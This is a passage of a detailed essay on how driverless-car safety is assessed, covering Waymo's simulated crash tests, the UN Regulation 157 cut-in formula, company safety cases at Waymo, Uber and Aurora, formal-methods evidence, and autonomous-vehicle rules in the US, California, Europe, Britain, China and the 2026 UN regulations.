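The initiator result is less impressive because police had reported many of the original drivers as impaired, and software cannot be intoxicated. Waymo (2020) had written a year earlier that an automated system's freedom from intoxication, distraction and drowsiness was a given, and not a sufficient measure of its safety. The responder cases are a harder test, but there are only 39. Each simulation also produced a single outcome and did not allow for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's behaviour. The assessment was not independent, as Claims Journal noted.

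Such a collection may be more useful for repeated testing as the software changes. Waymo also had thousands of less severe conflicts in its collision-avoidance tests, and could replay recorded drives with new software. Repeating these tests can show that an update has broken something the car used to do well, although it doesn't turn miles driven with the old software into evidence that the new software is safe.

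### A formula as a pass line

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads until they ask the driver to take over. One of its rules deals with the cut-in. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), published by the UN's economic commission for Europe, the automated car must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if three conditions hold. The other car keeps a steady speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision (TTC) satisfies

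TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35.

Here v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and TTC is the number of seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. According to *Test Scenarios*, a text from Germany's motor transport authority, the measurement applies when the other car has crossed the lane marking by more than 30 centimetres.

The gap between the cars is v_rel times TTC, so multiplying both sides by v_rel gives

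gap > 0.35·v_rel + v_rel²/(2 × 6).

This is the formula for the car and the wall, with the slower car as a moving wall, a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 24 km/h, v_rel is 10 metres per second and the TTC limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The automated car must therefore avoid a car that cuts in 13 metres ahead. If the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead, a collision would not break this rule, although *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) also has a general ban on causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

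The numbers came from negotiation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that Germany's expert presented the reasons for the cut-in requirement to the UN working group, which then discussed the terms of the formula as an open item. It also records that delegates later received a proposal to clarify how to measure the time to collision and which physical tests to carry out at approval.

This rule is close to a complete specification for proving that a car handles cut-ins correctly. Its conditions describe the other car's behaviour, and its requirement is precise enough for a computer to check. Wagner, of the German Aerospace Centre, has described first steps towards building such a lane-keeping system into a traffic simulator. Yet the regulation doesn't require a proof. The manufacturer satisfies the approval authority's technical service through an inspection of its safety approach and through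 track and road tests, which cover only some of the cut-ins the formula describes. Frazzoli couldn't find a mathematical definition of right of way, but regulators had written a mathematical rule for cut-ins and used it to judge the tests, so the lack of a precise rule can't explain why there was no proof for that manoeuvre.

Waymo had two reservations about safety models of this kind. People would have to agree on values for the formulas across a wide range of traffic situations, which gets harder as the cars move into more complex places. Some of the models also focus on whether the car is at fault, and don't fully address what it could reasonably do about someone else's mistake. The cut-in rule supports the first concern, since a single formula needed international negotiation. Scenario tests have the same problem, because their designers also have to decide how suddenly another car may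 cut in and how hard the automated car should be able to brake.

### Situations missing from the catalogue

A scenario catalogue can omit a situation that later causes a death. Waymo had driven over 20 million miles by September 2020. A type of situation that occurs once in 10 million miles has a 14 per cent chance of never appearing in that distance. If there are a hundred such types, about 14 will be missing from the recordings. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would meet each missing type about ten times a year.

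Crash records fill some of the gaps, but they describe the mistakes of human drivers. A driverless car can make mistakes that people rarely make, and records of human crashes can't be used to estimate how often. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged that their 72 crashes might not represent those of a widely deployed automated system. They also warned that engineers who judged a system by this small set alone might fit its design to those crashes.

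Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring coverage. Each test would count for a small neighbourhood of similar situations, and an authority would require safe results in a certain share of the neighbourhoods in the operational design domain. This would be better than a rule they criticise, which requires checks only on "a number of scenarios that are critical". But somebody has to decide how similar two situations must be for one test to cover both. If a car brakes for a pedestrian at 40 km/h and at 42, it will probably do so at 41, but a small change in the light can make a vision system miss the pedestrian. The measure also leaves out any variable that nobody thought to list.

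Defenders of scenario tests can reply that proofs also miss dangers nobody thought of, since someone building a model is as likely as a tester to forget that a lorry might shed its load. Testing even has an advantage, because engineers can add each unexpected event on the road to the catalogue of scenarios and run it on every later version of the software. Zhao and colleagues, who generally favour formal methods, accept that sampling explores unknown dangers with less bias. However, a danger may enter the catalogue only after members of the public have been exposed to it.

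### How closely the simulator matches the road

Groh, Wagner and colleagues, who worked on testing in PEGASUS, wrote that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole. They proposed running the same scenarios in simulation and on real roads and comparing the measurements. Where the measurements agree, testers can use the simulator to run additional variations of those scenarios. This is a sensible compromise, but it assumes that the simulation would also match real driving in the variations, which have not been checked on the road. The assumption is weakest for near-collisions, which are too dangerous to stage with real traffic.

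Waymo checks its simulator in a similar way. For example, it brakes a real car hard on a closed course to see whether the simulated car stops in the same distance. In the crash study, the simulator also reproduced the sensors' range, field of view and delays. The simulated behavior of other people is harder to check. A recording shows only how the driver behind responded to what the Waymo car actually did. If new software brakes earlier in the simulator, the recorded driver may hit the Waymo car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Waymo therefore has to model how that driver would have reacted, and it admits that this is fairly uncertain.

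In some trials, the company runs its software on public roads with a person at the wheel and uses the simulator only to work out what would have happened if the person had not taken over, so most of the driving is real. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) calls real-world testing essential alongside extensive simulation. Formal proof usually relies on much simpler models than simulation does, so doubts about the realism of simulation are not a reason to prefer proof.

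### Which driver to compare with

To judge whether the car should have avoided a crash, a tester has to decide what a good driver would have done. Average human performance is a weak benchmark because it includes drunk and sleepy drivers. Waymo considered a standard driving test but rejected it as too low a bar because it covers only basic skills in normal traffic.

Testers must turn Regulation 157's "competent and careful human driver" into numbers before they can simulate one, and the numbers they choose can decide whether a vehicle passes. In the cut-in example, with a speed difference of 10 metres per second, raising the driver's reaction time from 0.35 to 0.75 seconds increases the shortest gap at which the driver can avoid a collision from 11.8 to 15.8 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 14 metres would therefore be a failure with the shorter reaction time but excusable with the longer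 one.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, object to fixed reaction times, which they say regulators used for Regulation 157. People react at different speeds depending on how a situation develops, and it isn't always clear when to start measuring. They propose a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, a consistency no real driver achieves. The model's response time varies with the situation.

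The researchers compared NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes. Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for NIEON, and did better in every case. To isolate the emergency response, the researchers gave NIEON the same speed and position as the Waymo car when the conflict began. NIEON therefore benefited from Waymo's careful driving beforehand, which made it a stricter standard than a typical attentive driver.

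This is better evidence than a comparison with the original drivers, but it comes from only 16 conflicts, and Waymo built both the software and NIEON, the driver model it was compared with. Waymo has published its approach to NIEON, so outsiders can criticise it. In 2020, however, it wrote that the specific scenarios and metrics in its broader collision-avoidance tests were proprietary, so a regulator who wants to check those results depends on what Waymo chooses to disclose.

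## Safety cases and operational design domains as the companies' release gate

Before a company removes the human driver from its cars, it has to combine evidence from supervised miles, simulations, track tests and engineering analyses into one decision. Waymo's guidelines for approving a release, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), state that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into a single figure. The companies therefore use a safety case to argue that their cars are safe, as British defence suppliers did for their products long before them. They also make the argument easier by limiting where, when and how much the cars drive.

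### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run cars without drivers in the eastern district of a city, by day, on streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles per hour. Its top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk there. An invented safety case for this might look as follows:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The cars avoid crashes at least as well as a careful human driver would in this district. | 4,000 simulated conflicts, compared with a model driver; 300,000 miles in the district with a supervising driver | The simulator predicts other drivers' reactions only roughly. |
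| If a part fails, the car still comes to a safe stop. | Track tests in which engineers disconnect a sensor, a brake circuit or the main computer | Engineers tested one fault at a time. |
| The company will notice new dangers quickly and act on them. | Staff rosters, emergency drills, records from earlier operations | The drills involved no more than 20 cars. |

The sub-claims cover the car's behaviour, its equipment and the company's operations. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which explains how Waymo builds its safety case, sorts hazards the same way.

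Now a reviewer notices that all the supervised driving took place between nine and four o'clock. The claim covers driving "by day", which includes sunrise, when the sun shines straight into the cameras of a car heading east. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. Every figure in the table may be correct, but the evidence no longer supports the claim. The company can test at sunrise for some months, or narrow the claim to "between nine and four".

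Anyone who accepts the assumptions of the proof about the car and the wall must accept its conclusion. A safety case is weaker, because an engineer could accept all three sub-claims here and still reject the top claim. The sub-claims may miss a danger, and people disagree about which risks are unreasonable.

### Removing situations instead of solving them

Changing the hours removes low sun from the operational design domain (ODD), so the company doesn't have to show that its cameras can work in it. Similarly, a company that keeps its cars in the depot on freezing days doesn't need a reliable estimate of the grip under each tyre or the 110-metre gap from the wall example.

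Geographic limits are easy to enforce. Waymo explained in 2020 that its system will not accept a starting point, destination or route outside its approved area. Weather limits are harder to enforce because conditions can change during a trip. The car then has to recognise that it has left its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road. Recognising the change still depends on perception, but detecting heavy fog is easier than driving through it. An ODD also cannot exclude every difficult situation. A company can keep its cars off motorways, but there may be a child behind a parked car on any street with houses.

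Waymo's managers can also limit the number of miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles between cities and introduce new software to a few cars at a time. Favarò and colleagues treat these choices as part of the approval, which covers how a release goes ahead as well as whether it does. Suppose that a fleet would cause one serious injury every 5 million miles. If the company caps it at 500,000 miles until the next review, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will be seriously hurt before then. The cap limits the harm from a wrong decision, but it does not reduce the danger to a pedestrian who encounters one of the cars.

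This control depends on the business model. Waymo runs its own fleet and can withdraw it within hours. It wrote in 2020 that the readiness of a car sold to the public might be better judged by methods that assume one vehicle type, a broad ODD and an owner outside the developer's control.

### From suburb to city centre to freeway

Waymo's driverless service began in the suburbs of Phoenix and later expanded to San Francisco and to freeways. The company requires a new decision for any significant expansion of the ODD, new software, a major hardware change or the removal of the driver. It examines the removal of the driver in the most detail.

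In a quiet suburb with a 25 mph limit, a car with the brakes and reaction time from the wall example needs 13 metres to stop, so its sensors don't need a long range. If something breaks, stopping in the lane will usually cause little more than annoyance.

When the cars move to the city centre, the evidence about brakes, backup computers and steering mostly still applies, but the evidence about behaviour doesn't, because there are far more pedestrians and cyclists, and delivery vans block the lane. Engineers have to choose new test scenarios and work out a new human crash rate for comparison, since people crash at different rates on different streets. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's engineers write a report at this stage on how the new ODD differs from earlier ones and which test scenarios they have reused or created.

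On a freeway at 65 miles per hour, the same car needs 67 metres to stop, five times as far as in the suburb. The company therefore has to show that its sensors detect obstacles much farther away. It also has to make a new case for the safe stop, because a stationary car in a freeway lane is a serious hazard. Waymo's guidelines set separate targets for improper stops near high-speed routes and require a review of whether staff are ready to support freeway driving. The comparison with human drivers is also stricter, because in the German figures fatal crashes per kilometre are about a third as common on the Autobahn as on roads overall.

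The word "freeway" can also bring in situations that nobody has argued for, such as construction zones, unless the company excludes them.

### Uber's framework and UL 4600

Uber published the first safety-case framework for driverless cars on 16 July 2019, the year after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The framework started from the claim that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", according to Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars*. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety and a former NHTSA official, told Quartz that the industry could continue to self-certify and was not relying on the government for "a stamp of approval".

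The framework divided the claim into goals, and safety engineers disagreed about how much this achieved. In a mailing list message titled *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Thomas (2019) complained that Uber had avoided the hard questions of how safe is safe enough and what evidence would show it. He wanted to see one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, worked out in detail. Martin (2019) replied on the list that Uber had acted without a regulator forcing it to, while its rivals had published only marketing material. Both were right, but a company has to answer Thomas's questions before it can decide on a release.

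UL 4600, the first standard for the safety of a whole autonomous vehicle, followed in 2020. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, produced it with Edge Case Research, a safety firm in Pittsburgh. Assessors use it to check whether a safety case covers a minimum set of topics and whether its arguments and evidence are credible. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, write that the standard emphasises repeatable assessment of how thorough a case is. It doesn't prescribe a design method or a maximum crash rate. In the example, an assessor could object that the company had ignored low sun, but the standard would set no limit on crashes at sunrise.

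UL 4600 also does not cover test driving with a human supervisor, so companies have to write that part of the argument themselves. Even so, Wagner and Carlan, who both work for Edge Case, write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024) that safety cases have become "a best practice" for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 was published.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

When Waymo first described its release methods in October 2020, its cars had driven only 74,000 of their 20 million miles without a driver. With so little direct experience of driverless operation, the company relied on predictions from its other methods and on gradually increasing the number of driverless trips.

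The 2023 paper gave the argument a standard form. For each method, Waymo claims that a stated criterion shows something about driverless performance, and must then argue that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. In collision-avoidance tests, for example, the software must do at least as well as NIEON, the attentive model driver, across groups of scenarios. Waymo supports this claim with sub-claims that NIEON is a reasonable benchmark and that the simulations are credible. Favarò and colleagues call the paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", and they did not publish the safety case itself.

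The 2025 guidelines list twelve criteria. Several concern driving, such as predicted crash rates, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and dealt with every reported bug. No criterion takes priority over the rest, and a poor result on one seldom blocks a release by itself, although single events have done so in the past. The guidelines give no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to show that a vehicle was ready.

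Waymo applies the criteria to each new release. It uses its safety case to argue, more generally, that a release will be safe if the company follows this process properly.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, writes a separate safety case for each kind of operation. Beuse had moved there from Uber, and Aurora (2023) uses the five principles that Uber's Kenner (2019) presented in slides for the *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*. Under these principles, the vehicle should be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient against misuse and unavoidable events, and the company should keep improving and be trustworthy.

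Engineers select the claims that apply to a particular operation. While a human supervises the truck, the safety case includes claims about how Aurora hires, trains and monitors that person. When the truck runs without a supervisor, engineers replace those claims with ones about the truck's ability to detect a fault and stop safely by itself. Aurora says the case for driverless trucks that customers own and run has about 550 claims. It assigns each claim to a team that must produce the evidence.

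Aurora (2024) reported that the safety case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, was 97 per cent closed at the end of October 2024, and promised not to launch until it was complete. The percentage did not show how much risk remained, since the last 3 per cent could include the most important claim. The driverless service began in 2025 after pilot runs covering 3 million miles, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. Even if nobody had died in those miles, Aurora could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate was below about 90 times the human average, so the decision to remove the driver had to depend mainly on other parts of the safety case.

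### Who signs

At Waymo, three levels of staff take part in the decision. The expert responsible for each method reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then approves the release and sets its limits. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower one after a disappointing result. After launch, engineers on call day and night can stop all or part of the fleet.

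Motional, another driverless-car company, has a similar Safety Review Board of company leaders, and its staff can raise concerns anonymously, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026). All these people work for the company that wants to launch. Axios wrote in *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) that, unless Congress acted, companies would decide when their cars were safe, and that "just trust us" would not win public acceptance.

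Outsiders review some of the work. FreightWaves reports that the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system and that a board of outside experts advises the company. Such an audit examines how a company manages safety, not whether its trucks are ready. Edge Case went further and reviewed Aurora's safety case itself. But Edge Case disclosed in a June 2026 press release on Business Wire that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on its board, though it said he doesn't help select projects or influence reports. Edge Case helped write UL 4600, so it has the expertise for such a review, but a review by a firm with no ties to Aurora would be more convincing.

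The German research project UNICARagil gave an independent certification agency a formal role in releasing its four prototypes. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes the five stages of release, which began with a person driving at about 5 km/h and ended with a public demonstration. The agency observed tests, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against release. A committee then made the decision based on documents that included the agency's opinion. The demonstration took place on a test track in May 2023, where the stakes were much lower than in a commercial service, but the procedure shows that a developer can include an outside opinion without giving up the final decision.

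### Proof as evidence for one claim

A safety case can use a proof to support one of its claims. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the common engineering step of dividing a safety requirement among a car's parts. To keep pedestrians safe, for example, engineers set separate requirements for the parts that sense, plan and act. Each part might meet its own requirement while the car still hits someone. Tests are slow to reveal such a gap because a car that approaches a pedestrian too fast will hit them only if they step out.

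Krook and colleagues write an exact requirement for each part:

- Sensing never places a pedestrian who is within range more than a distance ε farther ahead than they really are.
- Planning demands the hardest possible braking as soon as waiting any longer would be unsafe.
- The car's actual acceleration never exceeds the requested one by more than δ.

They add an assumption about the ODD, that pedestrians never exceed a stated speed. If a theorem prover confirms that these statements together rule out a collision, the engineers know they have divided the requirement correctly. Krook and colleagues sketch this example without carrying out the proof, but Selvaraj's group had already proved a safety controller of the kind they have in mind.

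Real sensors sometimes fail to meet their requirement, so the safety case also needs probabilities. Krook and colleagues assume that a car on a 50 km/h urban road meets a pedestrian in its way once every 1,000 hours. They allow an impact at less than 10 km/h once every 100,000 hours, or in one encounter in 100. The engineers can divide this allowance, for instance letting sensing fail in 0.5 per cent of encounters, planning in 0.2 and braking in 0.3. The proof shows that a collision can happen only if one of the requirements or the ODD assumption fails. As long as the assumption holds, the chance of a collision is therefore at most the sum of these figures, even if the failures tend to occur together.

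Severe crashes are harder to rule out. The same method allows an impact above 40 km/h only once in a billion hours, or one encounter in a million. The proof reduces what the engineers have to measure, but by the reasoning used earlier for cut-ins, they would still need about 3 million recorded encounters without a sensing failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit.

It also helps with software updates. Engineers can check sensing against recorded drives, and those results remain valid after someone rewrites the planner, as long as the requirements stay the same. A crash rate for the whole car would have to be measured again. The argument includes no evidence for its assumption about pedestrians, and Krook and colleagues say that someone must validate it for the roads where the car will drive. They also think the method will be worth the effort only for some systems.

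Companies use checks similar to the runtime monitors that researchers have proved correct. Aurora surrounds its learned driving software with fixed rules from the traffic code, which it calls invariants. Aurora said this approach played "a critical role" in closing its driverless safety case because engineers could examine the software's decisions, according to Truckers News' *Aurora Innovation's driverless truck hits the highways of Texas*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, so that other software can check its output during the drive. Both companies present these checks as ways to validate the software's behavior, which is weaker than proving mathematically that the checks prevent collisions.

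### Bias, secrecy and mechanical checks

People whose job is to argue that a car is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias, especially when writers draw them as neat trees of separate claims. Favarò and colleagues accepted in 2023 that the criticism might apply to Waymo. They added columns for limitations and counter-arguments to their tables of claims and evidence. For each counter-argument, the writers must name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. Different people write the case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are sensible, but a Waymo employee still decides whether each counter-argument has been answered.

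John Rushby, a formal methods specialist at SRI International, wanted a computer to do part of the reviewing. He doubted that people could reliably spot a flaw in a document as large as a safety case, and *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) notes that researchers had found errors in several real ones. He translated a small published example into logic. Its main rule was that a system is safe if the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard on the list. Where a step depended on a document, such as a hazard analysis, a reviewer had to record that the document was adequate. A theorem prover then checked within seconds that the conclusion followed, and listed every judgement the conclusion relied on.

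In the invented case, such a program could detect that the claim begins at sunrise and the evidence at nine o'clock, provided someone had entered the hours in the logic. It could not identify low sun as a hazard if nobody had thought of it, and Rushby didn't expect it to. He wanted people to identify the hazards, and he wanted to automate the rest so that they had more time for such questions. This is a much smaller job for proof than verifying a car, and the logic is simple.

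Outsiders cannot make even these checks without the document. Loba and colleagues note that Waymo doesn't publish its release documents or its specific requirements for removing safety drivers. Aurora shares only the top four levels of its framework, where the claims are still too general to test. Beuse and Lieu reply that a reader would have to go through hundreds or thousands of pieces of evidence, and suggest a report that summarises them. A summary would help the public, but it would not let another engineer find the missing hours in the example. Beuse and Lieu also write that every company should openly share its safety case, though Aurora itself has not gone that far.

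Beuse and Lieu nevertheless oppose requiring safety cases by law. They fear that companies would then write them to satisfy an inspector, and that the exercise would lose its value as self-examination. An experienced practitioner had warned Rushby that authorities without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case after probing a few minor details. Despite these risks, California made a safety case a condition for its permits in April 2026.

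## What laws and technical standards asked for

California's safety-case requirement goes further than anything in American federal law. Two months after the state adopted it, a UN forum adopted a similar requirement that much of the world may follow. No vehicle law or regulation in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China requires a formal proof for deployment, and neither do the UN rules. Most of these laws and rules let a manufacturer offer a proof as evidence, and one voluntary standard recommends formal verification for the most critical software.

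### Federal law in the United States

American federal safety standards mostly cover a car's equipment rather than its driving decisions. The brake standard, for example, requires a light vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. In the wall example, this rule is about b, the rate at which the brakes slow the car. It doesn't cover whether the software applies the brakes when there is a wall ahead. NHTSA drew this distinction in June 2026, when it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive but keep the stopping distances. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency wrote that whether a car brakes appropriately in a particular situation was "an independent question".

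A company that installs an ADS in an otherwise ordinary car therefore needs no federal permission to deploy it, however badly the software drives. It needs permission before deployment only if it leaves out equipment that the standards require, such as pedals or mirrors. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds vehicles without manual controls, so in September 2025 it applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA can generally grant an exemption only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Zoox got its exemption in the summer of 2026. Techdirt reported that by September, NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin violated the existing standards.

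In its September 2016 policy, NHTSA considered "pre-market approval", under which it would have assessed an automated car before anyone could sell it, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. This would have required a new law, which Congress never passed. A year later, NHTSA replaced the policy with guidance that dropped the idea. The agency instead invited companies to publish voluntary self-assessments on twelve subjects, including validation methods and the conditions in which the system was designed to operate. It told companies that they did not have to delay deployment to do so.

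NHTSA came closer to formal models of driving in its December 2020 request for comment. The agency divided an ADS into sensing, perception, planning and control, and named RSS and a similar model from the chipmaker Nvidia, Safety Force Field, as examples of companies' attempts to define safe planning. It didn't propose to require either model. NHTSA thought a federal standard for ADS might be premature, and it asked the public which aspects of safety a future framework should cover.

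NHTSA first required crash reports under a 2021 order, and has since relaxed the requirement slightly. In the last days of the Biden administration, the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme of federal oversight, but it withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Covington reports that companies had expected few firms to take part, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

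NHTSA now plans a rule to assess the driving itself by identifying "behavioral competencies" and measuring them with objective, repeatable tests. It scheduled a first request for comment for October 2026, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

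Certainty of this kind and formal proof both need an exact requirement, so the planned rule could end up closer to a formal specification than a safety case is. The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157 shows that officials can write such a requirement for a single manoeuvre. NHTSA plans to check compliance with tests, but self-certification lets manufacturers use other methods, which could include proof, to satisfy themselves that their cars comply.

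### From a signature to a safety case in California

California's earlier deployment rules also relied heavily on the manufacturer's word. A company had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and, based on the results, was satisfied that they were safe for the state's roads. Since April 2026 it has had to explain its reasons in a safety case, which the DMV reviews. If the invented robotaxi company in the safety-case example applied for a permit, an official could notice that none of its supervised driving took place at sunrise. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

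### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and IEEE 2846

Engineers also work to international standards. These are voluntary, though carmakers often write them into contracts with suppliers.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including its software. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D based on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. In a car without a driver, the last factor cannot lower the grade.

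For each grade, the standard highly recommends a method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation for or against it. The 2018 edition's table for checking individual pieces of software makes no recommendation on formal verification at grades A and B, and recommends it at C and D. At all four grades, it highly recommends testing against the requirements and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Formal verification therefore ranks below testing even for software that could cause the worst accidents, and a company can follow the standard without using it.

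In the wall example, a car on ice could hit the wall even if its brakes, sensors and software all worked as designed. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers such dangers, including a camera that cannot see into low sun. Under the standard, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test the known hazardous ones and improve the design. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving on real roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A proof can help with a known scenario but is little use in finding unknown ones.

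IEEE 2846, also from 2022, grew out of Mobileye's proposal for a common standard based on RSS. Jack Weast of Intel, who had examined the RSS formula with Koopman and Osyk, chaired the working group. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a model of safe driving should include, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions or require companies to use RSS, which it gives only as an example.

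The safe distance depends on values that IEEE 2846 leaves open. The earlier RSS calculation gave 43 metres for a front car that could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. A company that assumed 6 instead would calculate 35 metres. A company using either value could follow the standard and prove that, under its own assumption, its car never hits the one in front. Mobileye's engineers had wanted regulation to set such values.

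### Europe, Britain and China

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, had a scope narrow enough for a mathematical rule. It first applied only to speeds of up to 60 km/h, and later allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver, so it could not list every manoeuvre. Instead, it combines tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management and a duty to report problems after approval. It suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. An authority that uses the target must therefore accept other evidence that a car meets it.

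Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles, which aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Ministers planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

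China has used pilot programs. Under a notice that four government bodies issued in November 2023, manufacturers can apply to put selected models on the road in selected cities after tests and an assessment of the company. China has also been writing a national regulation for ADS. In January 2026, its delegate told a UN working party that the regulation built on the draft UN rules and added more detailed provisions, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

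### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which share a technical basis but differ in legal force. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can adopt through its own procedures.

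UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an entry-into-force date roughly one month later, which was too early for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into domestic law.

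Both sets of rules first require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers during development, production and use on the road. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft technical regulation, people inside and outside the company must audit this system periodically. An auditor might ask who receives the report when a car brakes late at sunrise, how soon that person must act, and whether anyone acted in time on the last such report.

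The manufacturer must also write a safety case arguing that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk, and must describe the system's operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. The approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while the technical regulation lets a country assign the review to another assessor.

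Much of the evidence comes from tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible and must explain their limitations. Officials check that the test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can ask for a demonstration or further tests if they doubt a claim.

After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities, and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. Each vehicle must carry a recorder that stores safety-related data in a standard format, so that investigators don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of a crash.

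The rules for the driving itself are short and general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Mobileye wanted to promise much the same with RSS and needed pages of definitions to specify when a car causes a crash. Without such definitions, nobody can prove that a car obeys the rule. A manufacturer could write its own definitions in its safety case, prove that its planner satisfies them, and argue that they capture what the rule means, but the authority would still have to judge that argument.

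Even the list of things a car must avoid was disputed. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the group put off the question until July, noting that an annex already described animal behaviour. Anyone writing a formal specification would have to settle whether animals count before starting the proof.

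### Why the drafters avoided a pass mark

The drafters' Japanese co-chair told delegates that the rules put less weight on pass/fail tests than on the other evidence. The session record contains no detailed defence of this choice, but several reasons for it are clear from the drafters' task.

The rules apply to vehicles that do very different things, from a car that drives itself on a motorway and asks a human to take over, to a city-centre taxi with no controls. Testing how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in on a motorway would not show how the taxi responds to a child between two parked vans. The formula for cut-ins alone had taken international negotiation, and a complete set of pass/fail rules would have needed a formula for every important situation in every likely operational design domain (ODD).

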